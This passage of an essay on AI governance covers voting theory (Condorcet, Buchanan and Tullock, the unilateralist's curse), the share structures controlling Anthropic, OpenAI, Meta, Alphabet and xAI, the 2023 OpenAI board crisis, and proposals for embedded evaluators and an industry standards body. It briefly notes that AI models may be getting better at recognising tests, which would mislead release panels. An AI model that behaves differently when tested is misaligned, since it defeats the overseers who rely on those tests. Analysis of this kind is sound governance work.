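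*Institutional Change as a Response to Unrealized Threats* also found that leaders change W to protect themselves. Bueno de Mesquita and Smith estimated each leader's yearly risk of facing a revolution or a coup, then checked how W had changed two years later. Leaders tended to enlarge the coalition when revolution was the greater danger and to shrink it when a coup was. This supports the theory's claim that leaders care about W, but it makes the country comparisons harder to interpret. If a failing economy makes a revolution more likely and the leader responds by enlarging the coalition, the economy has affected W rather than W affecting the economy.

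### What happens in a laboratory

Experiments avoid some of these problems, because the researcher sets the rules and the groups don't differ in wealth or history. In *An Experimental Test of Selectorate Theory*, Bausch (2014) gave some groups democratic rules and others autocratic ones. Democratic leaders invested more in public goods, and their citizens earned more on average, while autocratic leaders earned more for themselves. This matches the theory's main prediction. Bausch also expected that democratic groups whose members could communicate would organise better for conflict. There was some evidence that they did, but they did not win more often.

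In a later experiment, reported in *Coalition Formation and Selectorate Theory*, Bausch (2017) had leaders compete against another group, divide the winnings within their own group, and then stand for reselection. Leaders who needed a large coalition relied heavily on public goods, while those who needed a small one were more likely to reward particular people. Because the experimenter controlled how large a coalition leaders needed to keep the job, this is the most direct evidence that coalition size itself affects what leaders do.

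Elections may also work by putting different people in charge. In *An Experimental Investigation of Electoral Delegation and the Provision of Public Goods*, Hamman, Weber and Woon found that groups with an elected leader fully provided a public good, even though the leader could have gained by contributing less. They did so mainly by electing generous leaders and replacing those who didn't deliver. But sometimes a majority just large enough to win took advantage of everyone else's contributions. Selectorate theory doesn't account for groups choosing more generous leaders, because it assumes that every leader has the same basic aim.

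That kind of majority fits an argument by Arena and Nicoletti. Using simpler models with the same core assumptions, they found that leaders with larger coalitions might provide club goods, which benefit everyone in a group and nobody outside it, such as a swimming pool open only to one town's residents. A leader who needs the support of half the country may therefore favour that half at the other half's expense. Arena and Nicoletti still think W matters, but their results make it less certain that enlarging a coalition helps those who remain outside it.

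### Supporters with power of their own

Political scientist Jessica Weeks, who wrote *Autocratic Audience Costs* (2008), objects that the elites in a small coalition often have power of their own. Selectorate theory expects these elites to be loyal because the next leader could easily replace them. But a general who commands troops or a party boss with thousands of followers may be someone any new leader would need.

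This can greatly change how much the leader has to pay. In the earlier money-only example, a leader with 10 supporters could keep each one loyal for 1,000, because a defector had only a 1% chance of a share worth 100,000. If each supporter is powerful enough to have a 90% chance, defecting is worth 90,000, so the leader has to spend 900,000 on the 10 supporters instead of 10,000. The supporters have much more control over her, but outsiders gain nothing, because 10 people would still rather have cash than a flood barrier.

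Some evidence fits Weeks's objection. According to research that Bueno de Mesquita and Smith cite, coalition members depose leaders far more often than the masses do. In 2019 insiders removed Abdelaziz Bouteflika in Algeria and Omar al-Bashir in Sudan after weeks of protest. Loyalty also fails early for many autocrats. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues report that about a third lose office within roughly a year.

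But selectorate theory also predicts that insiders will desert a leader who can no longer guarantee their rewards. Robert Mugabe kept the support of Zimbabwe's army and elite through an economic collapse. They turned on him after 37 years in power, when his health was failing and they feared his wife would succeed him. Those insiders clearly had the power to remove him, as Weeks would expect, but they used it only when their own futures were at risk, which fits selectorate theory.

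A proper test would compare two groups of leaders with equally small coalitions, one whose supporters control their own troops or party organisations and one whose supporters depend entirely on the leader. The usual measures of coalition size (W) are poorly suited to this. The newer measure treats succession as closed whether a family, an army or a party controls it, so it can give similar scores to a dictator surrounded by dependants and a dictator whose party could dismiss him. Until researchers separate these cases, the ratio of coalition to selectorate (W/S) is best read as a measure of loyalty only where supporters are easy to replace.

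### Applying the results to companies and regulators

None of these tests studied a company or a regulator. The laboratory results probably carry over best to companies, because they concern small groups and a leader trying to keep their job. They suggest that a chief executive who needs support from a broader group would share benefits more widely within it. If that group were shareholders or paying customers, the benefits could still be club goods, such as a higher share price or better protection for subscribers.

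The country results are harder to apply because countries with high W scores usually also have opposition parties, competitive elections and a free press, any of which might explain their better public services. A company that gave more people a vote on its leadership without giving them reliable information or a real alternative would be copying only part of what the researchers measured.

Weeks's objection may apply more strongly to companies than to states. A major investor or a supplier of computing power can be much harder to replace than an ordinary courtier, and key engineers can take their skills to a competitor. These people may restrain a chief executive, but they have no particular reason to do so for the public's benefit.

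The head of a regulator may owe the job to a single minister or president, which makes W tiny. She usually can't divide the agency's budget among her supporters, though she may be able to favour them in her rulings. Fixed terms and courts can protect her if she refuses to favour them. The simple version of the theory, in which leaders buy support with money, therefore fits regulators less well than it fits rulers.

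The tests are also of little use for judging small reforms, such as enlarging a company's board from eight directors to 12, because one step on the original W scale can separate a military government from a civilian one.

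## How group size affects errors, delay and vetoes

Enlarging a company's board from eight to 12 directors can change how often the board makes mistakes, how long it takes to decide, and how easily one director can block the rest, though it may barely change the chief executive's incentives. These effects can arise even when every director wants only what is best for everyone.

### When a larger group is more accurate

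The Marquis de Condorcet, a French mathematician and philosopher, published the best-known result about group accuracy in 1785. His jury theorem concerns a group that chooses between two options by majority vote, where one option is correct. It assumes that every member has the same chance of being right, that this chance is above 50%, and that members' errors are independent, so one member's mistake doesn't make another's more likely. Under these conditions, a larger group is more likely to be right, and its accuracy approaches 100% as it grows. (The theorem compares groups with odd numbers of members, which avoids ties.)

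Suppose three people are each right 60% of the time. All three are right in 0.6³ = 21.6% of cases, and exactly two are right in 3 × 0.6² × 0.4 = 43.2%, so the majority is right 64.8% of the time. A majority of 11 such people is right about 75% of the time, and a majority of 101 about 98%. But if each person is right only 40% of the time, a majority of 11 is right about 25% of the time and a majority of 101 about 2%.

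The theorem also applies only to questions with a correct answer that doesn't depend on the vote, such as whether a new AI model can break into a hospital's network. There may be no such answer to whether patients should bear a small risk of a break-in so that customers can have a better product. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* (2021) notes that philosophers dispute whether such moral questions have correct answers. Jury theorems also don't address whether people have a right to take part in the decision.

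### Why more people can make the same mistake

Real voters' errors are rarely independent. A secret ballot stops members from copying each other, but they may still have read the same misleading report or learned the same flawed method.

Suppose a panel uses one set of test results to judge whether a model is safe. In 80% of cases the results point the right way, and each member is right two-thirds of the time. In the other 20% the results are misleading, and each member is right one-third of the time. Each member is still right 60% of the time overall, as in the earlier example, but the panel does worse than the one in that example.

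| Panel size | Accuracy with independent errors | Accuracy with shared test results |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60% | 60% |
| 11 | 75% | 73% |
| 101 | 98% | 80% |
| 1,000,000 | Almost 100% | 80% |

Adding members to the group cancels out individual mistakes, but not errors in the test results they all rely on. If thezvi is right that AI models are getting better at recognising tests, these shared errors are a serious danger in release decisions, and adding people who read the same results would help less than running a different kind of test.

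If we treat the shared evidence as given, members' remaining errors could be independent, as Condorcet's jury theorem requires. But whenever that evidence is misleading, most members will probably be wrong, which breaks the theorem's other condition, that each member is right more than half the time. Dietrich (2008) argues that no single notion of probability justifies both conditions at once. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy accepts that larger groups can be more reliable but rejects the idea that a huge group is almost infallible.

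A company might use a panel of AI systems as extra reviewers, but shared errors can make the whole panel more likely to be wrong at once. *A latent dimension of Condorcet's jury theorem for multiple AI advisers* (2026) simulated 14 advisers that were each right 70% of the time. With independent errors, all 14 would be wrong together about once in 20 million cases. This rose to about once in 2,000 cases with a correlation of 0.2, on a scale where 1 means complete dependence, and to about once in 67 with a correlation of 0.5.

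*State-dependent error correlations shape voting thresholds in committees of AI agents* (2026) uses error correlations measured between models from different families to estimate how often a committee would be wrong. If each model is wrong 20% of the time, it estimates that a majority vote would be wrong about 4% to 18% of the time, even with an unlimited number of models. Unanimous approval can even be weak evidence of quality if models tend to agree more when they are wrong. These figures are for AI systems, and people's errors may be more or less correlated.

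### Adding less accurate members

New members may also be less accurate than existing ones. If an expert who is right 90% of the time decides by majority vote with two people who are each right 60% of the time, the group is right only 79% of the time. A panel of people who are each right 60% of the time would need about 40 members with independent errors to match the expert alone.

Discussion could make the newcomers more accurate by giving them information only the expert had. But it also gives everyone the same sources, so a persuasive mistake can spread. Very large groups may struggle to hold a useful discussion, and their members may prepare less carefully because each vote matters less. Accuracy can therefore peak at a finite group size, although no formula gives that size for every group.

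### The price of agreement

Jury theorems usually assume that everyone wants the same outcome. The economists James Buchanan and Gordon Tullock dropped that assumption in *The Calculus of Consent* (1962). In the chapter "A Generalized Economic Theory of Constitutions", they asked which voting rule a self-interested person would choose before knowing whether she would usually be on the winning side.

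She would weigh two costs. External costs are the harm she expects from decisions others make against her interests. They fall as the rule requires more people to agree, and reach zero under unanimity, because she can then block anything that would hurt her. Decision-making costs are the time and effort of reaching agreement, and the value of good agreements that never happen. They rise as more people have to agree.

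Decision-making costs rise especially fast near unanimity. Under majority rule, if one member demands too much, the others can find someone else to complete the majority. Under unanimity they need everyone, so each member can hold out for most of the gains. In a later chapter, *The Costs of Decision-Making*, Buchanan and Tullock give the example of towns where owners of 20% of the nearby property can block a change in how someone uses a piece of land. Persuading the other 80% is much easier than persuading everyone, because one stubborn owner can't block the change alone.

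The best rule has the lowest total cost. Buchanan and Tullock draw the costs as curves without numbers, but an invented example shows how to find the minimum.

Suppose ten hospitals share an AI system and need a rule for making joint decisions about it. If k hospitals have to agree, reaching a decision costs each hospital k² thousand dollars. For routine matters, such as the format of reports, each hospital expects external costs of 6 × (10 − k) thousand dollars. For riskier matters, such as which patient records the system can read, it expects 16 × (10 − k) thousand.

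| Hospitals that must agree (k) | Cost of deciding ($000) | Total for routine matters ($000) | Total for risky matters ($000) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 55 | 145 |
| 3 | 9 | **51** | 121 |
| 6 | 36 | 60 | 100 |
| 8 | 64 | 76 | **96** |
| 10 | 100 | 100 | 100 |

The best rule requires three hospitals to agree on routine matters and eight on risky ones, rather than a simple majority of six for either. Buchanan and Tullock also see nothing special about majority rule, and they expect people to want stricter rules for decisions that could take away their rights or property.

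Unanimity protects only the people who have a vote. The patients in this example have none, so they might not be protected even if all ten hospitals had to agree. Bystanders would be just as unprotected if ten AI companies agreed unanimously to release their models. Buchanan and Tullock would enlarge the group for as long as the harm to those left out outweighs the extra time and effort of including them. This favours large groups for decisions whose effects cross borders, but deciding also gets harder as the group grows, since a majority takes 51 people in a group of 100 and 501 in a group of 1,000.

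Their account also depends on people not knowing how a rule will affect them. They acknowledge that the account has little relevance where a dominant group can expect to stay dominant. AI developers already know that they will be developers, so they have a reason to favour rules that leave release decisions to them.

### When any one of several people can act

Letting one particular person decide is very different from letting anyone decide. Buchanan and Tullock point out that taxpayers would lose more if any resident could order road repairs at public expense than if a single commissioner made all the decisions.

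Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016), in *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, examine what happens when several people can each act alone and all of them want the best for everyone. They call the problem the unilateralist's curse. The more people who can act, the more likely it is that at least one will mistake a harmful action for a good one. If N people each make that mistake with probability p, independently of each other, the chance that someone goes ahead is:

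1 − (1 − p)^N

If ten companies could each release the same harmful AI system, and each independently had a 10% chance of wrongly judging it safe, the chance that at least one would release it would be 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or about 65%. With 20 companies it would be about 88%. The risk grows even if the companies' judgements aren't biased towards release, because the most optimistic company decides the outcome.

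A real example is Thomas Austin, a wealthy landowner who introduced wild rabbits to Australia in 1859, expecting little harm. Many other people could have introduced them, but he was the one who did. The rabbits multiplied and destroyed large areas of farmland.

Vetoes create the opposite problem. If all ten companies must approve a good system, and each has a 10% chance of wrongly rejecting it, they block it 65% of the time. The table covers rules between these extremes, still assuming independent errors.

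| Approvals needed, out of ten | Chance of releasing a harmful system | Chance of blocking a good system |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 65% | Almost zero |
| 3 | 7% | Almost zero |
| 6 | About 1 in 7,000 | About 1 in 600 |
| 8 | Almost zero | 7% |
| 10 | Almost zero | 65% |

Majority rule makes both mistakes unlikely, but only because the companies err independently. If the same flawed test led all ten companies to judge a harmful system safe, every one of these rules would allow its deployment.

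The effect of a reform depends on whether it adds people who can act alone or people who must agree. If OpenAI needed an outside panel's approval for each release, more people would have to agree before OpenAI could release a model, but other developers could still release similar models without asking that panel. The number of actors who could cause the harm would stay the same.

An agreement among developers could close this gap, but it might be fragile. If a pause works only when all ten companies join, each effectively has a veto. If each independently has a 10% chance of wrongly refusing, the pause fails about 65% of the time.

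Holding a model back can still gain time, but *Who Does Withholding Delay?* (2026) warns that it delays only those who can't get similar abilities elsewhere. In its mathematical model, restricting access can hurt defenders more than attackers if the attackers find substitutes faster. Release isn't necessarily better, because open access also helps opportunistic attackers and some losses are permanent.

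### Ways to reduce the curse

People who can act alone could start by sharing their evidence, but they may still disagree. They may also not know who else could act, and sometimes the information is dangerous to share.

Each person could instead be more cautious. Someone about to act alone should ask why nobody else has, since the others may have seen evidence against it. In one model that Bostrom and colleagues examine, if only one person can act, she should do so whenever her estimate of the benefit is above zero. If two people can act, each should do so only if her estimate is above 0.54 times the typical error in their estimates. With four people, the threshold rises to the full size of the typical error. This approach requires people to know roughly how many others could act, and to do some difficult reasoning.

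A third option is for each person to accept the group's decision even when they disagree with it. Letting the tallest person decide would remove the bias towards action, because height is unrelated to optimism, but nobody would have much confidence in the result. A majority vote is more accurate and easier to accept. Scientists have also agreed to wait, as in 1974, when American microbiologists paused research that combined DNA from different organisms. The following year they agreed on safety guidelines at a conference in Asilomar, California.

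A vote limited to people who can act has a bias towards acting, because some of those who thought the action harmful may never have developed the ability to carry it out. In a vote among frontier AI companies, for instance, people who decided against building frontier AI would have no say. Bostrom and colleagues suggest there may be good reasons to include such people, or everyone the decision affects, but leave the question open.

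Deferring to the group can also suppress valuable dissent. In 1971 Daniel Ellsberg leaked the Pentagon Papers, which showed how badly the Vietnam War was going for the United States. Most of his colleagues with access to the documents would probably have voted against releasing them. *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good* argues that acting alone has generally benefited the world, and notes that Bostrom and colleagues concede history doesn't clearly support their principle.

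Bostrom and colleagues reply that people may remember the successes better than the failures, and that past societies may have discouraged independent action so strongly that encouraging it helped. Both replies are plausible, but neither shows which bias is stronger now. Reversibility seems a better guide to when several people should have to agree. The case for requiring agreement is strongest when an action can't be undone. A newspaper can't take back a leaked document, and a company can't recall a model once strangers have copied its weights. A company can usually restart a paused training run, so letting one person pause it does much less harm.

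### What happens when nobody agrees

A veto player is a person or body whose agreement is needed to change the status quo. A president and each chamber of a legislature can all be veto players. In *Veto Players*, the political scientist George Tsebelis argues that policy becomes harder to change as the number of veto players grows or their preferences move further apart. According to a review from the Independent Institute, Buchanan and Tullock had already made the point about the number of veto players.

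How far apart veto players' preferences are can matter more than how many veto players there are. Three directors who want exactly the same thing are no harder to satisfy than one, while two who want opposite things may never agree on any change.

Whether vetoes make AI safer depends on what happens when the deciding group fails to agree. If a company needs a licence to release a model, a veto over the licence stops the release, but if companies may release models unless a new law forbids it, a veto over the law lets the releases continue. A legislature with many veto players might therefore protect the public well under the first system and poorly under the second.

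The same vetoes could also stop a government from updating an outdated safety rule or lifting a restriction that no longer helps anyone. One partial remedy is to give emergency restrictions an end date, so that continuing them requires fresh agreement. A bad restriction is then less likely to stay in place by accident, but opponents can also end a good one by refusing to renew it.

### The case for small expert bodies

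A small expert body can act quickly in an emergency, such as OpenAI's training incident of September 2026. It can also keep secrets more easily. If each person who knows about a dangerous weakness has a 1% chance of revealing it, the chance of a leak is about 5% when five people know and 63% when 100 do. The public may need to know that a model is dangerous without learning exactly how to misuse it.

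Technical knowledge is perhaps the best argument for letting experts decide. The philosopher Jason Brennan defends epistocracy, or rule by the knowledgeable. *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance* (Rost, 2026) summarises him as arguing that voters have proved incompetent enough to justify limiting their political participation. Condorcet's arithmetic supports Brennan when each voter is more likely to be wrong than right. A hundred and one voters who are each right 40% of the time will almost always choose the wrong answer, while one expert who is right 90% of the time will usually choose correctly.

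Hélène Landemore, a political theorist, argues that groups of people who think differently can reason together better than individual experts. Their members are less likely to all make the same mistake. A safety team whose members all trained in the same field and rely on the same tests may have much less independent judgement than its size suggests. But diversity doesn't replace basic knowledge. Someone who has never heard of a cyberattack method probably needs a good explanation before she can judge whether a model makes such an attack easier, and a panel would need time to provide one.

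The philosopher David Estlund accepts that some people may know more than others but denies that this gives them a right to rule. He calls inferring authority from knowledge the "expert/boss fallacy". An engineer may know better than anyone whether a bridge will stand, but that doesn't entitle her to decide whether the town should build it. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Estlund also argues that nobody can identify the more competent people beyond reasonable doubt, so those excluded from a decision could fairly object.

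That second argument is weaker for narrow technical questions. Researchers can check whose predictions about a model's hacking ability come true, though they may have few cases to learn from. No similar test shows who is best at deciding how much risk strangers should bear, so Estlund's objection is much stronger on that question.

Central banks offer a possible compromise. Legislatures often give a central bank a goal, such as low inflation, and let it set interest rates. An elected legislature could similarly decide how much risk of a serious accident is acceptable, and experts could judge whether a particular model stays within that limit. OpenAI's own experts may be as able as a regulator's, but they work for a business that profits from releases.

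Rost notes that delegation to bodies such as central banks works because the people who delegate can monitor the results and take the power back. Monitoring the results would be harder with AI. Anyone can look up the inflation rate, but several years without a disaster might mean the experts judged the risks well or everyone was lucky. If the experts wrongly blocked a useful model, the public might never learn what it had missed. A legislature would therefore need access to the experts' tests and reasoning, and its own independent specialists to check them.

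## Who controls the AI companies

The people who test frontier models work for executives, who answer to a board of directors. The board can normally dismiss the chief executive, and whoever elects the directors can normally replace the board. In most listed companies, shareholders elect the directors, with one vote per share. At the main AI developers, that power belongs to one or two founders, to a trust and a group of founders, or to a board that picks its own members.

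### Anthropic's two special shares

Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, filed for a stock-market listing on 26 October 2026. Anthropic's *Form S-1* (2026), the prospectus for the listing, describes five classes of shares. The public can buy only Class A. Two of the other classes have one share each, and together these two shares determine who sits on the board.

Anthropic set up the Long-Term Benefit Trust in 2023 to help keep the company to its stated purpose of developing advanced AI responsibly for humanity's long-term benefit. It intends the trustees to have no financial interest in the outcome. The trust holds the Class T share, which lets the trustees elect and remove a majority of the directors. That majority is four of seven, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via ‘Founder LLC’*, which describes a September draft of the filing. The share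 gives the trust no say in other shareholder business and no claim on profits.

The Class F share goes to Founder LLC, a company that Anthropic's seven co-founders own. It carries 50.1% of the votes on general shareholder matters, including the election of the other three directors, and Anthropic can't dilute it by issuing more stock. The Class A shares together carry the remaining 49.9%, but the founders own some of these too, so the public gets less than that. *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports that Anthropic warns buyers they generally can't affect the result of a vote "regardless of how they vote".

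Amazon and Google hold mostly Class N shares, which earn the same money as Class A shares but carry no ordinary vote. Employees other than the founders receive Class E shares, which earn nothing and carry a vote on only a few matters.

Anthropic's founders have far more control than ownership. Financial Express, citing the revised prospectus, reports that each holds between 241 and 245 million Class A shares, for a total of about 1.7 billion. (The count includes some stock options and some shares that Dario Amodei, the chief executive, votes for other people.) Lichtenberg puts 846.8 million shares at about 5% of the company, so the founders have roughly 10%. They have pledged to give away 80% of their equity. If they all do, they will own about 2% of the company and still cast 50.1% of the votes.

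### How few people have to agree

Each continuing founder has one vote inside Founder LLC, and a majority of them directs the entire 50.1%. A majority is four people while all seven founders remain, three when five remain, and two when three remain. The Class F share disappears only after membership has stayed below three for 90 days. A founder can lose membership by quitting, dying, selling too many shares or being removed for "cause".

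If the founders can't reach a majority, the Class F votes split in the same proportions as the Class A votes, which leaves the decision to the other shareholders. Seven founders voting yes or no can't tie, so a deadlock would require an abstention, a departure or a choice among several options. If one founder left, the remaining six could split three–three.

The trust has five seats, four of which were filled in late October. The chair, Neil Shah, runs the Clinton Health Access Initiative. Richard Fontaine runs a national security think tank, Ben Bernanke used to head the US Federal Reserve, and Christopher Stubbs is a Harvard physicist. If the trustees decide by simple majority, three people can choose the directors who control the board. The actual rule could be stricter. *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026) notes that the trust agreement isn't public and that the trustees elect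 their own successors.

Anthropic's executives and staff decide how to train and deploy Claude, according to *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (Popular AI, 2026). The trustees and founders choose directors, and the directors supervise management, but neither the trust nor Founder LLC decides when to release a model. The trustees advise the company's leaders on major decisions about AI risk, according to CNA, but the leaders can ignore the advice. NDTV Profit points out that the trust cannot dismiss Amodei directly. Its four directors would have to do so, and the trust could replace them if they refused.

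Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, and his sister Daniela, its president, will hold two of the seven board seats, and the Class F and Class A holders will elect one more director. If that director sides with the Amodeis, the chief executive needs the support of only one of the trust's four directors to survive a vote against him.

A trust may also lose its majority if it is slow to fill a seat. According to loops, the trust had filled only three of its four board seats in early October. That left six directors, who could tie, and the company's charter at the time let the chief executive break ties.

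According to thezvi, in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, the founders and employees can also overrule the trust if they act together, despite its board majority. Employees receive Class E votes almost entirely in proportion to the shares they have pledged to charity, so a few early staff with large holdings could have much more voting power than recent recruits. The charter that loops examined gave founders and employees no such power, because the trust's share could not be converted into an ordinary one without the trust's consent. If thezvi is right about the new structure, people who work or have worked at Anthropic have the final say.

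### OpenAI, Meta, Alphabet and xAI

OpenAI started as a nonprofit, and a nonprofit called the OpenAI Foundation still controls its business. Since October 2025 the business has been a public benefit corporation, like Anthropic. The directors of such a company must weigh shareholders' profits alongside its stated public purpose and the interests of the people it affects. When OpenAI announced the new structure, the Foundation owned about 26% of the business, Microsoft owned about 27%, and staff and other investors held the rest. Those stakes have probably shrunk since, because OpenAI has raised more money.

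The Foundation can appoint and remove all the directors of the business, a power that doesn't depend on its 26% stake. Anthropic's trust chooses only a majority of that company's directors. OpenAI therefore has, on paper, a stronger body above it than Anthropic does, and it has the same public benefit status. This makes it hard to agree with Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (2026), which rates Anthropic's status as a bigger deal than OpenAI's foundation. But the Foundation's board and the company's board had nearly the same members when the structure took effect, so the Foundation was largely supervising itself. The Foundation's directors also choose their own successors.

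The OpenAI Foundation's Safety and Security Committee has a direct power over releases that Anthropic's trustees lack. Delaware's attorney general, whose office reviewed OpenAI's restructuring, announced in October 2025 that the committee could halt a release even when a model met the company's own risk thresholds. The Associated Press reported the following month that the committee had four members. If it decides by simple majority, three people could stop a model that the chief executive wanted to release.

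The legal duty to consider affected people gives them very little power to enforce it. Under Delaware corporation law, only shareholders with a large enough stake can sue a public benefit corporation's directors for failing to balance competing interests properly. A patient whose records an AI agent exposed couldn't sue on those grounds, though they might have others.

Meta, Alphabet and the parent company of xAI have no comparable trust or foundation. Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's founder and chief executive, held about 61% of the votes, according to Meta's 2025 proxy statement. Google's founders, Larry Page and Sergey Brin, together held just over half the votes in Alphabet, according to its annual report for 2024, but neither had a majority alone. Elon Musk's rocket company, SpaceX, owns xAI, and The Straits Times describes SpaceX's 2026 stock-market listing as concentrating power with him.

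| Company | Who chooses the directors | Smallest group that could force out the chief executive | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | The trust chooses four of seven; the founders' share normally decides the other three | Four directors, whom three trustees could replace if a simple majority is enough | The Straits Times; Financial Express |
| OpenAI | The OpenAI Foundation's board | A majority of that board, or about five people in October 2025 | OpenAI's announcement of October 2025 |
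| Meta | Zuckerberg | Nobody against his wishes | Meta's proxy statement |
| Alphabet | Page and Brin, if they agree | The two of them, by replacing the board if necessary | Alphabet's annual report |
| xAI | Musk, through SpaceX | Probably nobody against his wishes | The Straits Times |

Shareholders can object to a founder's decisions but cannot outvote him. Activist shareholders tried for years to raise the issue of children's safety at Meta's annual meetings, and Meta resisted. The Straits Times reports that in August 2026 Meta agreed to pay up to $18 billion to resolve the matter. The shareholders had identified a real risk to children and to their own money, but they could not make the company act on it.

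Investors still buy such shares. Lichtenberg cites the finance professor Jay Ritter, who found that 15 of the 31 technology companies that went public in the United States in 2025 had more than one class of stock. Since 1980, technology companies with several classes have beaten comparable stocks by about 19 percentage points over their first three years, while those with a single class have trailed by 2.4 points. Founder control may not have caused the difference, since founders of the most promising companies can demand the most votes. The comparison also covers only shareholder returns, and a company can do well for its shareholders while putting other people at risk.

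### What OpenAI's board could not do

Formal rules determine who can vote, but a decision may not hold if the losing side can take away something the company needs, as OpenAI's directors discovered in November 2023.

In November 2023, OpenAI's nonprofit board had six members, including Sam Altman, the chief executive, and Greg Brockman, the board's chair. On 17 November the other four dismissed Altman, saying he had not been "consistently candid" with them, and removed Brockman as chair. They needed nobody else's approval. Microsoft had committed about $13 billion to OpenAI but had no seat on the board, and it learned of the decision just before the public did.

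By Monday, Microsoft had offered Altman and Brockman jobs running a new AI research group. More than 700 of OpenAI's roughly 770 employees signed a letter threatening to follow them unless the board resigned and brought Altman back. The signatories included Ilya Sutskever, one of the four directors who had voted to dismiss Altman. Late on Tuesday, OpenAI announced an agreement for Altman to return under a new board.

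Four people were enough to dismiss Altman, but several hundred employees and Microsoft, none of whom had a vote, could prevent the dismissal from lasting. Without its employees, OpenAI would have had little more than its existing models, and Microsoft supplied the computers that ran them. This fits Jessica Weeks's objection to selectorate theory, because these supporters had power of their own.

The board's defeat was not complete. Altman and Brockman stayed off the new board at first, Adam D'Angelo kept his seat from the old one, and Altman agreed to an investigation, which the law firm WilmerHale carried out. According to OpenAI's summary in March 2024, WilmerHale concluded that the directors had acted within their discretion, but that Altman's conduct "did not mandate removal". Altman then rejoined the board.

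Hundreds of employees is a large coalition for a company, but they couldn't stand in for the public because they shared interests that outsiders didn't have. Many believed in Altman and thought the board had behaved recklessly. Many also owned OpenAI shares, and investors were preparing to buy some of those shares at a price that valued the company at about $86 billion. Altman's dismissal put that sale in doubt.

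Anthropic's trustees could face a similar revolt if their directors dismissed Amodei. The co-founders left OpenAI together in 2020 and have stayed united since, so several might leave with him. Amazon and Google have almost no votes, but Anthropic depends on their data centres. Anthropic has committed to spending $111 billion with Google and $110 billion with Amazon, according to the Wall Street Journal, as quoted by thezvi.

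Investors may have less leverage because Anthropic had about $132 billion in cash and short-term investments at the end of June 2026, and could probably survive for a while without raising more. But thezvi puts its total commitments for computing at roughly $800 billion. Over several years Anthropic will have to earn or raise far more than it has now, which gives customers and lenders some influence that the share structure doesn't reflect.

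In July 2026 employees issued another letter, *Pacing the Frontier*, this time about the speed of AI development rather than one person's job. The 2023 letter worked because employees credibly threatened to leave and Microsoft had jobs waiting for them. Threatening to resign over the pace of development is harder when the obvious alternative employers are also racing. Executives can ignore a letter that carries no such threat, just as they can ignore a survey.

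### The case for founders and trustees

Anthropic argues that ordinary shareholder control would endanger its mission. Shareholders might prefer an early release to further safety work, or sell the company to a buyer with no interest in its purpose. The Straits Times reports that Anthropic calls its founders "distinctly equipped to be stewards of our mission" in its prospectus. Anthropic also tells investors that it may make decisions against their financial interests.

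UA.News' *Anthropic founders to hold 50.1% of voting rights* relays a warning from the prospectus that the voting structure could make it harder to push through an unwanted merger or remove directors. Someone who trusts the founders would see these restrictions on shareholders as the purpose of the design, because they protect against a takeover by people who care less about safety.

Anthropic's founders can point to some evidence that they don't act only for profit. The company limited access to Mythos Preview, a model with unusually strong hacking abilities, instead of selling it more widely. It has also chosen not to develop image and video generators, despite their commercial appeal, to save its computing power for research and safety. Limiting Mythos Preview is the better evidence, because concentrating on a few products can also be good business. The founders' pledge to give away 80%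 of their equity also weakens their financial motive, though people can want power or prestige as much as money.

Control by seven people also has an advantage over control by one. Amodei can't direct the Class F share unless three other founders agree, whereas Zuckerberg needs nobody's agreement at Meta. How much this improves decisions is uncertain. The seven have worked closely together for years, some for more than a decade, and they probably share many assumptions, so they may make the same mistakes.

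The main objection is that nobody outside the company can vote to replace the founders or the trustees, although customers can leave and governments can pass laws. The trustees choose their successors, so if they gradually came to share management's views, the trust could stay that way indefinitely. Anthropic warns that the interests of the trust and the founders may differ from those of other shareholders. They may also differ from those of people who own no shares, who would still have no vote even if the public's Class A shares carried full control.

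Protecting an AI company's founders from shareholders doesn't remove the pressure from competitors. In thezvi's reading of the prospectus, Anthropic's core plan is to use AI to build better AI, and its business will lose to its rivals if this fails. Founders who sincerely put safety first could therefore still decide against slowing down, for fear of losing to rivals. thezvi also thinks the trust looks like a good governance body rather than an AI safety body, which fits the careers of its four members.

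### Embedded evaluators and the pace of development

Amodei addressed that problem in his essay *We Must Pace the Frontier* on 12 September 2026. According to the news agency ANI, he proposed three steps: outside evaluators embedded in AI companies, industry-wide coordination on the pace of progress, and cooperation between countries. Anthropic committed to the first step without waiting for anyone else. Altman agreed that the industry needed to pace itself and promised that OpenAI would match the commitment on evaluators.

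An embedded evaluator works inside the developer instead of testing a finished model from outside. She might see a dangerous result during training, weeks before a release, and ask to see tests the company would rather not discuss. Her access could help outsiders judge decisions like those on GPT-6.1 and GPT-6.2.

An evaluator who observes a company's decision can change it only if she can publish her findings, alert a regulator or veto a release. Her independence depends on who pays her and whether the company can dismiss her. A company that could end the arrangement after an unwelcome report would be almost as free to act as it was without an evaluator.

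The other two steps depend on what rivals do. In thezvi's reading of the prospectus, Anthropic will accept evaluators but won't slow down alone, because it thinks pacing works only if the whole industry does it. That argument is reasonable, since a developer that stops alone may fall behind less careful ones, but waiting for everyone lets any one rival prevent a slowdown.

### The planned Standards Authority for Frontier AI

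Coordination needs an organisation to set the rules and check that companies follow them. In July 2026 Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, Alphabet's AI laboratory, proposed a standards body for frontier AI modelled on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), a private organisation that regulates American brokerage firms.

The industry pays for FINRA, but FINRA has powers that a trade association lacks. Federal law requires most firms that sell securities to the public to join it. It can fine its members or expel them, and expulsion effectively puts a firm out of that business. A government agency, the Securities and Exchange Commission, approves most of FINRA's rules and can overturn its penalties. FINRA can therefore draw on the industry's knowledge and money while the government keeps the power to correct it.

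TechCentral's *The plan to stop AI from breaking the world* sets out how Hassabis's version would work:

- AI companies would pay for the body, and the US government would back it.
- Independent technical experts would hold most of the board seats, alongside representatives of industry, government and open-source developers.
- Developers would at first submit models voluntarily, up to 30 days before release, for tests of hacking, biological and deceptive abilities.
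- Once the tests had proved reliable, a frontier model would have to pass them before its developer could deploy it in the United States.

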